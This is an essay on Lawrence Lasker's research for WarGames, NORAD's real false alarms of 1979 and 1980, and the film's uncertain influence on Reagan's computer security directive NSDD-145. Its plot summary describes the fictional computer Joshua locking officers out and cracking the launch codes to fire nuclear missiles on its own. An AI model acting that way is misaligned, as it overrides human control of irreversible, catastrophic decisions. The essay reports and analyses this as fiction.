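# Lawrence Lasker, WarGames, and the fear of AI in nuclear command

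## Who Lasker is and how the WarGames script was researched

Lawrence Lasker is an American screenwriter and film producer. With Walter F. Parkes he wrote *WarGames* (1983), a thriller in which the US military gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and the computer nearly starts a war. Lasker has said very little on record about artificial intelligence, but he is mentioned in arguments about AI and nuclear weapons because the film is still the example many people use. In KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters...* (2023), the radio host Scott Simon opened his interview with Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher with a new book on AI and nuclear war, by asking whether AI makes catastrophes like the ones in *WarGames*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *The Terminator* more or less likely. In Decipher's *Why WarGames is Still Predicting the Future 40 Years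 Later* (2025), the hosts of a computer security podcast linked the film to a present-day "race to take humans out of the loop".

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI and nuclear weapons, gave Lasker and Parkes its *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023) for *WarGames*. They shared it with the makers of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, for "helping to prevent nuclear war". That is a lot to credit to a teen thriller, and the case for it relies heavily on the fact that President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David.

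Much of the story takes place at NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the US and Canadian body that watches for missile and air attack. NORAD is part of nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures, sensors and communications a government uses to monitor its nuclear weapons and to order their launch or hold them back. The real NORAD supplies warning. In 1983 Strategic Air Command, not NORAD, commanded the missiles. When the film begins, there is a human in the loop, meaning the system cannot launch unless a person decides it should.

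In WarGames, a surprise drill shows that many missile officers will not turn their keys, and the Air Force replaces them with WOPR, a computer that continually simulates nuclear wars. David Lightman, a Seattle teenager looking for unreleased video games, dials into WOPR without knowing what it is and starts a game of nuclear war with its program, Joshua. NORAD's officers mistake the simulated Soviet strike for a real one, while Joshua, which cannot tell the game from reality, keeps playing and tries to get the launch codes. David and Stephen Falken, the reclusive scientist who wrote the program, stop it by having it play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

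### A career of looking things up

Lasker had a background in journalism and worked as a script reader at Orion Pictures before he sold anything of his own. Parkes, a friend from Yale, had worked in documentaries and already had an Oscar nomination for *The California Reich*, a film about American Nazis. *WarGames* earned the pair an Oscar nomination for best original screenplay. They later made *Project X* (1987), in which the Air Force trains chimpanzees on flight simulators for a radiation experiment; the courtroom drama *True Believer* (1989); and *Awakenings* (1990), about patients who wake after decades in a catatonic state. *Awakenings* received three Oscar nominations, including one for best picture.

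Their next script together, *Sneakers* (1992), grew directly out of *WarGames*. According to Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Too Many Secrets* (2017), the two writers came across the word "sneakers" while researching the earlier film and at first thought it meant young hackers. It actually meant teams of security experts, also called tiger teams, who break into a building or computer system at the owner's request, without warning the staff, to find its weaknesses. Lasker and Parkes spent about ten years on the script with Phil Alden Robinson, who directed the film. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised them on *WarGames*, thinks people overstate the connection. In Duo's *Q&A*, he said that *Sneakers* dealt with physical security and *WarGames* with computer security. Still, Lewis says he did some of his early hacking with permission, as a sort of hired tester, which is more or less the job that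 *Sneakers* is about.

*Sneakers*, a short memoir on the university website of Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, describes how Lasker worked. After *WarGames*, Lasker phoned Adleman about a possible film on cryptography and mentioned in passing another idea, about patients who wake up after years. Adleman said the second idea sounded far more interesting, and heard no more of Lasker until *Awakenings* came out. Lasker later asked him for help with the film *Sneakers*, which needed a mathematician lecturing on a breakthrough in factoring large numbers, the problem whose difficulty protects RSA. Adleman wrote the lecture and made careful slides on his computer in return for an introduction to Robert Redford. Lasker had someone redraw the slides by hand because that looked more realistic, and Adleman conceded that he was right.

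### The Genius

*WarGames* began in 1979 as *The Genius*, a story with no computers in it. Nearly all the evidence about what happened next comes from interviews the participants gave 25 to 40 years later, after the film had become famous, and their accounts differ on several points.

They do agree on how the idea began. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker says he saw a television documentary about Stephen Hawking, the physicist whose illness was gradually taking away his speech. He was struck by the thought that Hawking might one day find a unified field theory, a single account of the forces of nature, and be unable to tell anyone. Lasker thought Hawking would need a successor who could follow his thinking, and he imagined a juvenile delinquent whose trouble was that he was too clever for the place he lived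 in. Parkes had been thinking about a similar idea. In StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*, an interview with both men for the film's fortieth anniversary, he recalls a book about an ordinary family, he thinks in Kansas, whose child turned out to be a prodigy.

Lasker and Parkes had two characters with a reason to need each other, but no way for them to meet and no particular subject. Parkes insists in the StarTalk conversation that nuclear war and computers both entered the story through research. Falken is what remains of the original scientist, and he keeps that character's first name. The bond between teacher and heir, which was the whole point of *The Genius*, was reduced to a few scenes.

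### The advisers

Peter Schwartz, a futurist at SRI, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, suggested that the military's interest in video games would bring the script's kid and dying scientist together. The writers told StarTalk that they called SRI the week after they got their deal and gave its press officer a rough idea of the story. He invited them up for the following Tuesday and had about five meetings waiting. They said the people they met explained why the writers had come and what they should be asking. In the last meeting, with a group of futurists, Schwartz asked whether they knew what Atari was doing, then told them that the military was trying to build on the same video games.

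Much of the plot is already in that remark. Schwartz had connected games, bright young hackers and the armed forces, and the film keeps all three. Falken is a scientist who taught a military computer to play games, and David finds him because he wants a new game. But the plot still needed a way for a teenager in his bedroom to reach a defence computer.

Keith Critchlow, Parkes's partner on *The California Reich*, supplied the means when he told them that computers could communicate over ordinary telephone lines. "We had no idea, and that's what made it click," Lasker says in MEL Magazine. A home computer with a modem, the device that turns data into sound for a phone line and back again, could reach a large machine anywhere that also had a modem. The story depends on this fact, yet in 1979 two educated men with a professional interest in the subject did not know it. In the StarTalk interview,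 the writers describe the discovery in nearly the same terms ("there's our movie") but do not mention Critchlow.

The writers worried that the military would keep its most sensitive computer off the public telephone network. Lasker lived a few blocks from RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica with Air Force funding, where he found Willis Ware. Ware had helped build one of the first electronic computers in the 1940s and, according to RAND's *Willis Ware, Computer Pioneer, Helped Build Early Machines and Warned About Security*, worked at RAND for more than 55 years. He had been warning the government about insecure networks since 1967. Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, that Ware had helped design NORAD's software and that he dismissed the writers' worry. Ware told them that no usable computer is completely secure. He said NORAD's machine was supposed to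 be closed to outside callers, but some officers liked to work from home on weekends and left a port open for themselves, so a stranger who dialled the right number could get in too.

Lasker valued Ware's temperament as much as his facts. Other experts told the writers why a scene could not happen, while Ware asked what they needed and found a way to do it. That made him a good film adviser, but it is also a reason for some caution about treating his answer as a finding about NORAD. His words survive as remembered conversation, and the wording varies between accounts. The officers leave an "open door" in MEL Magazine, a "port" in Kaplan and a "back door" on StarTalk. The word for NORAD's assurances is "malarkey" in one interview and a ruder word in another.

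The plot of *WarGames* uses both a port and a back door. The port is a modem that someone has left switched on, which lets a stranger reach the login screen and no further. A back door is a hidden or informal way into a system that bypasses its normal login. David's computer finds WOPR because the machine answers a telephone, which is Ware's point about officers working from home. David gets in only after he learns that programmers sometimes leave themselves a private password, and guesses that Falken used the name of his dead son, Joshua. The StarTalk conversation also touches on back doors that programmers leave without telling anybody. These are more worrying than open modems because the people in charge of the machine cannot close an entrance they don't know about.

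### The hacker

Lewis supplied the details of David's hacking. He belonged to the computer club at the University of California, Los Angeles, and met the writers through a friend who worked as a secretary at a talent agency. His best-known contribution is the dialling trick, in which a program rings one telephone number after another and notes those answered by a modem so that the hacker can call back later. Kaplan, who does not name the friend who told the writers about it, says that hackers called this "demon-dialing". It is now known as "war dialing", a name that comes from the film, as Lewis told VentureBeat at a hacker convention in 2008. In the film, David sets his computer to call every number in Sunnyvale, California, where he believes a games company is based, and WOPR is among the machines that answer.

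Lewis also took Lasker to a meeting of computer hobbyists and gave Parkes a demonstration of hacking, probably the first either writer had seen. Lewis won't say what he broke into. He says the early screenplay showed more hacking technique than the finished film and had a darker David. The director, John Badham, thought audiences of the time would not be able to follow the technical detail.

Lewis also helped with the ending. While working on it, one of the writers phoned him to ask how you would get a computer to play against itself, and Lewis answered, "Number of players? Zero." The exchange went into the film almost unchanged, with David asking and Falken answering. Tic-tac-toe is always a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a program that plays both sides well gets draw after draw. Joshua runs through the game faster and faster, then tries its nuclear war plans in the same way, finds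 no winner in any of them, and calls off the launch. Without some device of this kind, a person would have had to unplug or outwit the machine, instead of the machine learning the lesson by itself.

Lewis told Duo that the character of David Lightman owed more to him than to anyone else "by far". Lasker more modestly says that some of what David does in the film comes from what Lewis did in life. Lewis also points out that as a teenager he cared about the military and went to meetings of defence electronics societies, whereas David cares about games and has no idea what he has found. David's interest in games seems to come from Schwartz.

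There is a larger disagreement about who turned *The Genius* into a film about hacking. Lewis says the story had nothing to do with hacking until the writers met him. Lasker credits Critchlow with the decisive moment, while in the StarTalk account Schwartz first brings the boy and the scientist together. These claims are largely compatible, since the script needed a setting, a telephone connection and a method of breaking in, which are separate things. Lasker was there for the whole process and Lewis for only part of it, which is some reason to prefer Lasker's account. Lewis also says that between the Hawking story and the finished film there was a version about weapons in space, with lasers and particle beams, which the writers dropped in favour of a break-in at NORAD. Lasker doesn't mention this version.

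The dates are the least certain part of this account. Lewis told VentureBeat that he met the writers at the beginning of 1979, and later told Duo that it was 1978 or 1979. In MEL Magazine he places the meeting around the time of Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence plan. That cannot be right, because Reagan announced the plan in March 1983, less than three months before *WarGames* opened. Lewis is probably confusing it with the discarded version of the script about space weapons. Lasker puts most of the research in 1979, while Kaplan says the writers took their question to Ware in 1980.

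Two outside events help to date the research roughly. The writers remember the evening news reporting, while they were working on the script, that a simulation tape had set off a false warning of attack. That incident took place in November 1979. They also toured NORAD and met its commander, General James Hartinger, who took up the post only at the start of 1980. The research must therefore have continued into 1980, and the writers already had the main idea of the plot by the time they saw the command centre.

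## How the film argues against removing people from the launch decision

By the time Hartinger met the writers, they had a plot in which several things go wrong one after another. Some are failures of automation or computer security, and others come from people believing what they see on a screen. The strength of the film's case for keeping people in the launch decision depends on which of these caused the crisis.

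### The accident, step by step

The film opens with a drill in an underground launch centre, where two officers believe they have a genuine order to fire. The captain won't turn his key until he reaches someone by telephone, and the lieutenant points a pistol at him. Across the missile force, 22% of crews fail to launch. John McKittrick, the civilian in charge of NORAD's computers, says the trouble with these officers is that they are human, and proposes installing electronic relays operated by WOPR. The president would still give the order, and only the people who carry it out would be removed. He presents the plan as a way of keeping control at the top. General Jack Beringer, who commands NORAD, objects to it but loses the argument.

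David then gets in through Falken's back door and picks the Soviet side in a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR feeds the big screens in NORAD's command centre, where the game's missiles appear as if they were real. The officers prepare for war until the engineers realise it is a simulation. Joshua goes on playing after David has gone, because its goal is to win and the game isn't over. When David asks whether this is a game or real, Joshua, which makes the same moves either way, asks what the difference is. Mandel (2021), in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, treats that exchange as the centre of the film and reads the film as questioning whether the distinction matters at all.

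In the last act the screens show an all-out Soviet attack. Falken asks Beringer why the Soviets would strike without provocation, and with so many weapons that the United States would have no choice but to annihilate them. He tells Beringer that the general is listening to a machine and should not act like one. Beringer waits while his staff telephone the bases due to be hit first. The predicted moment of impact passes, and the people at the bases are still talking.

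WOPR then locks the staff out and starts working out the launch codes by trial and error, so that it can fire the missiles itself. Nobody dares unplug it because, as McKittrick explains, the computers in the silos would treat a shutdown as a sign that the Soviets had destroyed NORAD, and would launch. Only the tic-tac-toe lesson stops WOPR.

Poor security explains very little beyond how David got in, since an authorised engineer running the same exercise on the same machine could have caused the same scare. Until Beringer decides to wait, the danger comes from people trusting the screen, because any American launch would still be a human decision. After that, the danger comes entirely from automation. The program doesn't distinguish an exercise from a war, relays have replaced officers, and the silos are set to fire if headquarters stops communicating.

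### Seventy-eight crews out of a hundred

Although one captain in the film refuses to turn his key, the missile crews were a weak safeguard against a false launch order, and McKittrick gave up little protection by removing them. If 22 of every hundred crews refuse a false order, the other 78 still launch, which is enough for a nuclear war. If each crew decides independently, each would have to refuse about 99.3% of the time to give even a one-in-two chance that none of the hundred launches.

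At that rate the missiles would be useless for deterrence, which requires an enemy to believe that an attack would bring retaliation. A crew underground sees only the order and can't tell whether the warning behind it is true, so it would be as reluctant to launch after a real attack as after a false warning. Any reluctance that helps prevent a mistaken launch also makes retaliation less likely.

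McKittrick's worry is therefore legitimate, though the film's own figure makes it look small. An attacker who knew that 22% of American crews would refuse to launch would still face the other 78%. The missing crews would matter more if a first strike had already destroyed most of the silos. Even so, replacing them would be a small gain compared with the risk of wiring the missiles to a computer.

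Doubt about the warning itself has a different effect, because if the commander decides that the attack on the screen isn't happening, all hundred crews stay idle. He can also check the screen against other evidence, so his doubt need not weaken the response to a real attack. The captain in the opening scene was asking for something like this check when he wanted someone on the telephone, but the drill didn't allow for a second source.

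Keeping the officers in the silos would not have fully protected against Joshua either. Once it had found the right codes, Joshua could have sent the crews a properly authenticated order, and judging by the drill, most of them would have obeyed it. Their presence would have added some delay and the chance of a telephone call.

### The machine gets the right answer

*WarGames* is awkward to use as an argument against machines because the machine saves everyone. In the StarTalk interview, one of the hosts remarks that the AI turned out to know better than people do.

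One reply is that Joshua concludes that nuclear war has no winner only because David and Falken set it the right problem. A better reply is that this conclusion is about strategy, and Joshua still has not found out that there were no Soviet missiles. The confusion between exercise and reality that started the crisis remains at the end, and it stops mattering only because Joshua has decided not to play.

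The lesson of the tic-tac-toe scene is also less comforting than it seems. If the computer controlling the missiles has concluded that launching them is always pointless, the missile force in effect has a refusal rate of 100%. Most viewers will be glad of that, but an enemy who found out would have no reason to fear the missiles. The film ends before addressing this.

### 9 November 1979

The false warning of November 1979 was a real accident much like the film's. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, described it in an account for President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on with a White House cover note, *NORAD False Alarm*. A test attack scenario had got into NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it was designed to. NORAD staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

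Brown wrote that within about a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them showed none, and the warning satellites had detected no launches. Senior officers held a threat assessment conference, the emergency call one level below the one that brings in the president, and judged the warning false in less than six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president aboard.

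Beringer has to wait for the predicted explosions before he can be sure. The real officers did not have to wait because they had independent sensors. The film leaves these sensors out, which makes the choice between trusting the screen and trusting one's instincts starker than it was in reality.

The reassurance took longer to reach the White House than Brown's six minutes suggest. The historian William Burr quotes a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on these alarms. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke to a call from his military assistant, William Odom, reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems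 showed nothing. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the exact numbers may have changed in the retelling.

NORAD was testing software on its new computers when the simulated attack moved from the test into the regular display, for reasons that nobody established. People often call this the training-tape incident because they believe somebody loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive considers a distortion. Hartinger (1980), reporting to the Air Force chief of staff after four months of investigation, said that his staff could not reproduce the failure and left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had been refused the money. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, NORAD afterwards built a test site away from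 its headquarters to keep test data out of the live system.

Sources disagree on whether any nuclear forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews ran to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear force raised its alert level. He had good reason to reassure the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the event, and the account of the bomber crews sounds a lot like what happened the following June.

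### June 1980

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), traced the next alarms to a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD continuously sent a filler message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of those zeros with twos.

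At about 2.26 on the morning of 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff rang NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, then filled again with missiles of a different kind, while the Pentagon's screens showed something else. Within minutes, the officers concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. NORAD couldn't see the problem directly because it had no display of the data it was sending out.

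On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews went out to their aircraft again.

Hart and Goldwater thought that people had done their job. Americans depended on these computers, they wrote, but "we are not controlled by them". That is fair for the missiles but less so for the bombers. Until June 1980 the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. A person was in the loop, but his orders left him about as little discretion as McKittrick's relays. The senators defended the alert as prudent because it was reversible and the crews had only minutes to get away. Strategic Air Command changed the rule anyway, so that in most conditions the officer would first compare NORAD's message with data coming directly from the sensors.

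Senators Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been anywhere near nuclear war, while GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Nothing in the June timeline was irreversible, so the senators seem closer to the truth about what happened. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, raises the more serious objection. He asks what the officers would have done if the false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The check that worked in 1979 and 1980 depended on the sensors showing nothing. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and the apparent path of one was alarming enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If both had happened on the same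 night, the satellites would have detected real launches.

### The story about Walter Cronkite

In the StarTalk interview, Lasker recalls how he and Parkes learned of one of these alarms. They were in his Santa Monica apartment, wondering whether anyone would believe their plot, when he turned on the CBS Evening News. The presenter, Walter Cronkite, led with the news that for three minutes the day before, the United States had gone on "a full-scale nuclear alert" because somebody had left a simulation tape in a computer. The two writers switched off the television and carried on.

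Only the November alarm involved a simulation, and officials disclosed it the next day, according to the press report excerpted in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). But the next day was a Saturday, and Cronkite presented the weekday programme. The three minutes sound more like June 1980, since NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* and The Christian Science Monitor's *US computer goof alerts planes for Soviet 'attack'* both reported an alert of that length. However, Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also has the test data running for three minutes on that date, so the length doesn't settle which alarm it was. June also fits badly because the Pentagon announced Tuesday's alarm on Thursday, too late for a newsreader to say it happened yesterday.

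Lasker most likely heard about the November alarm within a few days, and the details have become more dramatic with retelling. "Full-scale nuclear alert" is an exaggeration if Brown's memo is right. The Air Force Historical Foundation credits the incident with inspiring the film, but the writers say they already had the plot and were worried that it was far-fetched.

### Hartinger's loop

Hartinger gave Lasker his best evidence that the film was about a real problem. At the end of the NORAD tour, the general told the writers he understood they were writing a movie about him, then took them for a drink. Lasker told MEL Magazine that Hartinger loved the film's message about keeping humans in the loop. Hartinger said the Defense Department was always pressing him to "get humans out of the loop so we can move faster". He also said that there had been false alarms, and that he slept well knowing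 he was in charge.

Lasker was recalling a conversation from forty years earlier, and there is some reason to doubt the last part, because Beringer says almost the same thing in the film, that he sleeps well knowing there are men in the silos. Either the writers gave Hartinger's line to the character he inspired, or Lasker has mixed some of the script into his memory of the general. The rest is plausible, since Hartinger had just signed the report on the November alarm, and his command's computers would fail again within months.

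Beringer's version of the line is about the officers with the keys, though, while Hartinger was talking about himself, and his job was to say whether a warning was real. Under the procedures that Hart and Goldwater describe, the NORAD commander's judgement determined whether the first-level conference ended or moved up to the next level. His doubt could hold back all hundred crews, and if Lasker remembers correctly, the department wanted to save time at that step.

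The pressure to decide quickly arose because a missile from a submarine could arrive within minutes and destroy the command posts before anyone had finished deliberating. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear alert policy, thought that American planners weakened the requirement to confirm an attack before responding when, in the late 1970s, they adopted the option of launching before the incoming missiles landed. The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, which the National Security Archive compares to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. If the leadership went silent and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the whole missile force, making retaliation possible even after a strike had killed the people entitled to order it. McKittrick's silos follow the same reasoning,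 but they fire when NORAD goes dead without needing officers to send the order.

### What Lasker has said since

Lasker has not set out a developed position on modern AI. Interviewers have asked him about *WarGames* for decades, but mostly about hackers and presidents. Wired's *WarGames* (2008), an oral history for the film's twenty-fifth anniversary, covers how the film made hacker culture respectable and whether it changed defence policy. In MEL Magazine's 2020 oral history, he comes closest to stating a principle when he summarises the film's message as "don't get humans out of the loop", and there he is talking about nuclear weapons.

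The 2023 StarTalk conversation covers AI at more length, but the transcript does not label its speakers, so it would be easy to mistake other people's opinions for Lasker's. The firmest statement comes from the host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who says he served on a Pentagon advisory board that concluded AI could help identify targets but a human must make any decision to kill. One of the writers responds by recalling the film's opening, in which the missile commanders fail their test and the machines take over.

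The remarks about AI films appear to be Parkes's, since the speaker refers to "Larry and I". He says that films about AI still rely on ideas from twenty years ago and that the issue has become much more complex. He also suggests a sequel in which Joshua has been loose in cyberspace, learning, while the line between the virtual and physical worlds wears away. When Tyson asks what film the world needs now, the first reply seems to be Lasker's. He says he has given it some thought but has no definitive answer yet.

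## What the film did to Reagan, NSDD-145 and computer crime law

Most accounts of how *WarGames* changed government policy repeat the same story. Lasker arranged for Reagan to see the film, and Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. On 8 June he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

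There is good evidence that Reagan watched WarGames, but weaker evidence that the film influenced policy. The film is about accidental nuclear war, while the policies linked to it address spies and hackers.

### The screening

Lasker is the only source for how the film reached the president. His parents, the actress Jane Greer and the producer Edward Lasker, often had the Reagans to dinner on Saturdays, and as a boy he passed round the hors d'oeuvres. He told MEL Magazine that shortly before *WarGames* opened he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway and signalled that he would call her. The next day he phoned her office and arranged the screening. His account may well be true, but the Reagans might have seen the film anyway, since they regularly watched new releases. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) records that they watched *Return of the Jedi* two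 nights before *WarGames*.

Mark Weinberg, then an assistant White House press secretary, was in the room. He remembers everyone turning to look at the president's telephone when the general on screen demanded to speak to the president. When the film ended, nobody spoke until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor, referring to the scene in which David uses the pull tab of a drinks can to make a payphone work, said that it could and that he had done it himself.

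Her question is almost the same as the one Reagan reportedly asked Vessey four days later, and Reagan may have borrowed it from her. But Weinberg recounted her question to MEL Magazine in 2020, four years after Kaplan's book had publicised Reagan's, so Weinberg may have attributed Reagan's words to her.

Weinberg thought she was asking about a computer malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear war. He summarized the plot similarly in The Washington Times (2018), where he wrote that a military computer "goes haywire" and did not mention a break-in.

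Weinberg wrote that article to urge President Trump to watch *WarGames* before meeting Kim Jong-un. He said it was the only one of the hundreds of films he had seen with Reagan that he knew had affected the president's thinking. Two years later he told MEL Magazine it was "just not true" that films had influenced Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because he had already written in 2018 that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's opposition to nuclear weapons and did not create it. Weinberg seems to think that Reagan kept thinking about the film but didn't change his views because of it.

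Weinberg also says Reagan supported the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" plan, because he feared an accidental launch. The plan came before the film, and its remedy, shooting down missiles already in flight, was different from the film's.

### The Cabinet Room

Two journalists, Lou Cannon and Kaplan, describe Reagan retelling the plot at the White House. Cannon, who covered him for The Washington Post, included the episode in a 1991 biography. *Wired's 25th Anniversary Tribute to 'Wargames'* (Movie Mom, 2008) quotes a summary of Cannon's account, in which Reagan interrupted a closed briefing on the MX nuclear missile to ask some moderate members of Congress whether they had seen the film. He was well into the plot when one of them said, "Don't tell the ending." In Kaplan's account, Reagan puts down his index cards in front of senior cabinet members and sixteen members of Congress,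 some of whom hide smiles. Kaplan may have drawn on Cannon, so the accounts may not be independent.

Reagan did meet congressional leaders that morning. The schedule in Reagan Library (1983) gives him an hour with them in the Cabinet Room from ten. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) noted that they had discussed the recent economic summit and arms talks with the Soviet Union, and that two Democratic leaders had stayed away. He did not mention the film. The omission proves little, because he covered the whole day in one paragraph, including a visit from a champion basketball team, though he did include a senator's remark to him that laser defences against missiles were closer than people thought.

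Reagan was at the meeting to talk about the summit and arms control, and he digressed to the film. A later account in *AMMC #2*, a film newsletter, exaggerates this, saying he held the meeting to discuss the film's implications for national security.

### "Much worse than you think"

Kaplan seems to be the only source for the exchange with Vessey, and he was writing 33 years after the event. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) says that he used interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library, but he doesn't say which of them supplied Vessey's reply. Later retellings repeat his account, so they add no support. Even Parkes learned of the film's part in the directive only when Kaplan interviewed him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*.

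Kaplan quotes Reagan as asking, "Could something like this really happen?" The next sentence, about whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers, is outside the quotation marks and appears to be Kaplan's interpretation. In New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston quoted both sentences as Reagan's, so Reagan appears to ask about hacking. If Reagan was asking the same thing as his wife, he wanted to know whether a computer could start a war by mistake.

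The reply Reagan received was about break-ins. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defence for command, control, communications and intelligence, who had once worked at the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones. According to Kaplan, Latham knew that the agency had long been getting into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed that those countries could one day do the same to the United States. Latham's job also covered command and control, so he could have replied about false alarms and launch procedures, which were closer to the film's plot.

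### What was already under way

Latham could answer quickly because specialists had been worrying about this for years. Willis Ware, who later advised the film's writers, warned in a 1967 paper that once many people could use a computer from unprotected places, an intruder who got into one part of a network could roam through the rest. He was particularly concerned about defence contractors who wanted to keep classified and unclassified files on the same machine. Lawrence Roberts was chief scientist of the ARPANET, the Pentagon research network that preceded the internet. He begged his superiors not to make him deal with security yet, saying it would be like requiring the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

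By the end of Carter's presidency, though, the NSA was setting up a Computer Security Center to test the Defense Department's hardware and software. Ware sat on the agency's scientific advisory board, and Kaplan says Ware and Latham were old friends. Latham therefore did not need a film to learn of Ware's warning, although Reagan may have.

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in Hollywood, told MEL Magazine that science advisers often hope a film will frighten the public into supporting their cause. He calls this "The WarGames Effect". The name is odd because Lasker and Parkes went to Ware with a plot problem, and nothing in their account suggests that Ware was trying to influence policy.

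Government papers from 1983 give NSDD-145 a more routine origin. A routing sheet dated 7 September in the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) has the subject "Revision of PD/NSC-24", Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. A National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite the directive. The group first met on 29 August, with a draft the NSA had prepared. The CIA officer who filled in the sheet warned that adding computers greatly changed the directive's scope and that the NSA's role was controversial, but did not mention the film or a question from the president.

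The group met about eleven weeks after Vessey's answer, which is equally consistent with Kaplan's version and with officials updating a six-year-old policy.

The addition of computers is the change most likely to owe something to *WarGames*, and it nearly failed. Papers in CIA (1983) show that the agency's deputy director persuaded the drafters to limit the directive to communications. In February 1984 the NSA produced a new draft containing, as one CIA official complained, "all the things we were against in the earlier version". If Reagan had personally demanded protection against hackers, his staff probably would not have let the CIA take computers out. But John Poindexter of the National Security Council had signed the new draft, so the White House may have wanted computers back in.

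Reagan's question probably brought senior officials' attention to a revision that the NSA wanted for its own reasons, and the government would likely have issued a similar directive without the film. The CIA papers make it harder to believe Bankston's claim to MEL Magazine that no other work had affected American cybersecurity policy more directly. The historian Julian Zelizer makes a more modest claim in WFDD's *The history of Hollywood and national security* (2026), that *WarGames* helped ordinary viewers imagine problems the new technology might create.

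### What Reagan ordered

NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is mostly about which officials should protect information and who should supervise them. The national security adviser would chair a steering group of cabinet members and other senior officials. Latham's office would chair a larger committee under it, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, which would write the detailed policies. The secretary of defence would be responsible for carrying them out, and the director of the NSA, as "national manager", would do most of the work.

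That job gave the NSA's director authority to examine government systems for weaknesses and to approve all security standards and equipment. But the director could not monitor a system without telling the head of the agency concerned, or examine another department's facilities without permission.

Agencies had to protect classified information and unclassified information whose loss could harm national security, starting with computers connected to telecommunications lines. David got into WOPR through such a connection, but those computers were also the obvious place to start when extending a telecommunications policy to computers.

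Kaplan says the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, whether it belonged to the government, a business or a private person. The signed text is narrower. The government was to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies, with no power to compel them. An earlier White House draft covered private information whose loss could affect "the national interest or the rights of US persons", but the final version covered only information whose loss could affect national security.

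There were still grounds for objecting, some of which the CIA had raised early on. CIA reviewers compared the old and new policies and pointed out that under Carter's directive the NSA's director had been one of ten equal members of a committee. The new policy would make the director dominant in a field where they thought the NSA had shown no expertise. In Congress the opposition came from Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and civil libertarian. He did not want an agency whose job was spying on foreigners to have any part in Americans' daily lives, and the NSA was about to set security standards for ordinary civilian departments.

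The GAO, Congress's own auditor, called the directive a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), but Brooks still got a law passed to override it. *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, identifies the law as the Computer Security Act of 1987 and says it left the NSA in control of military computers only.

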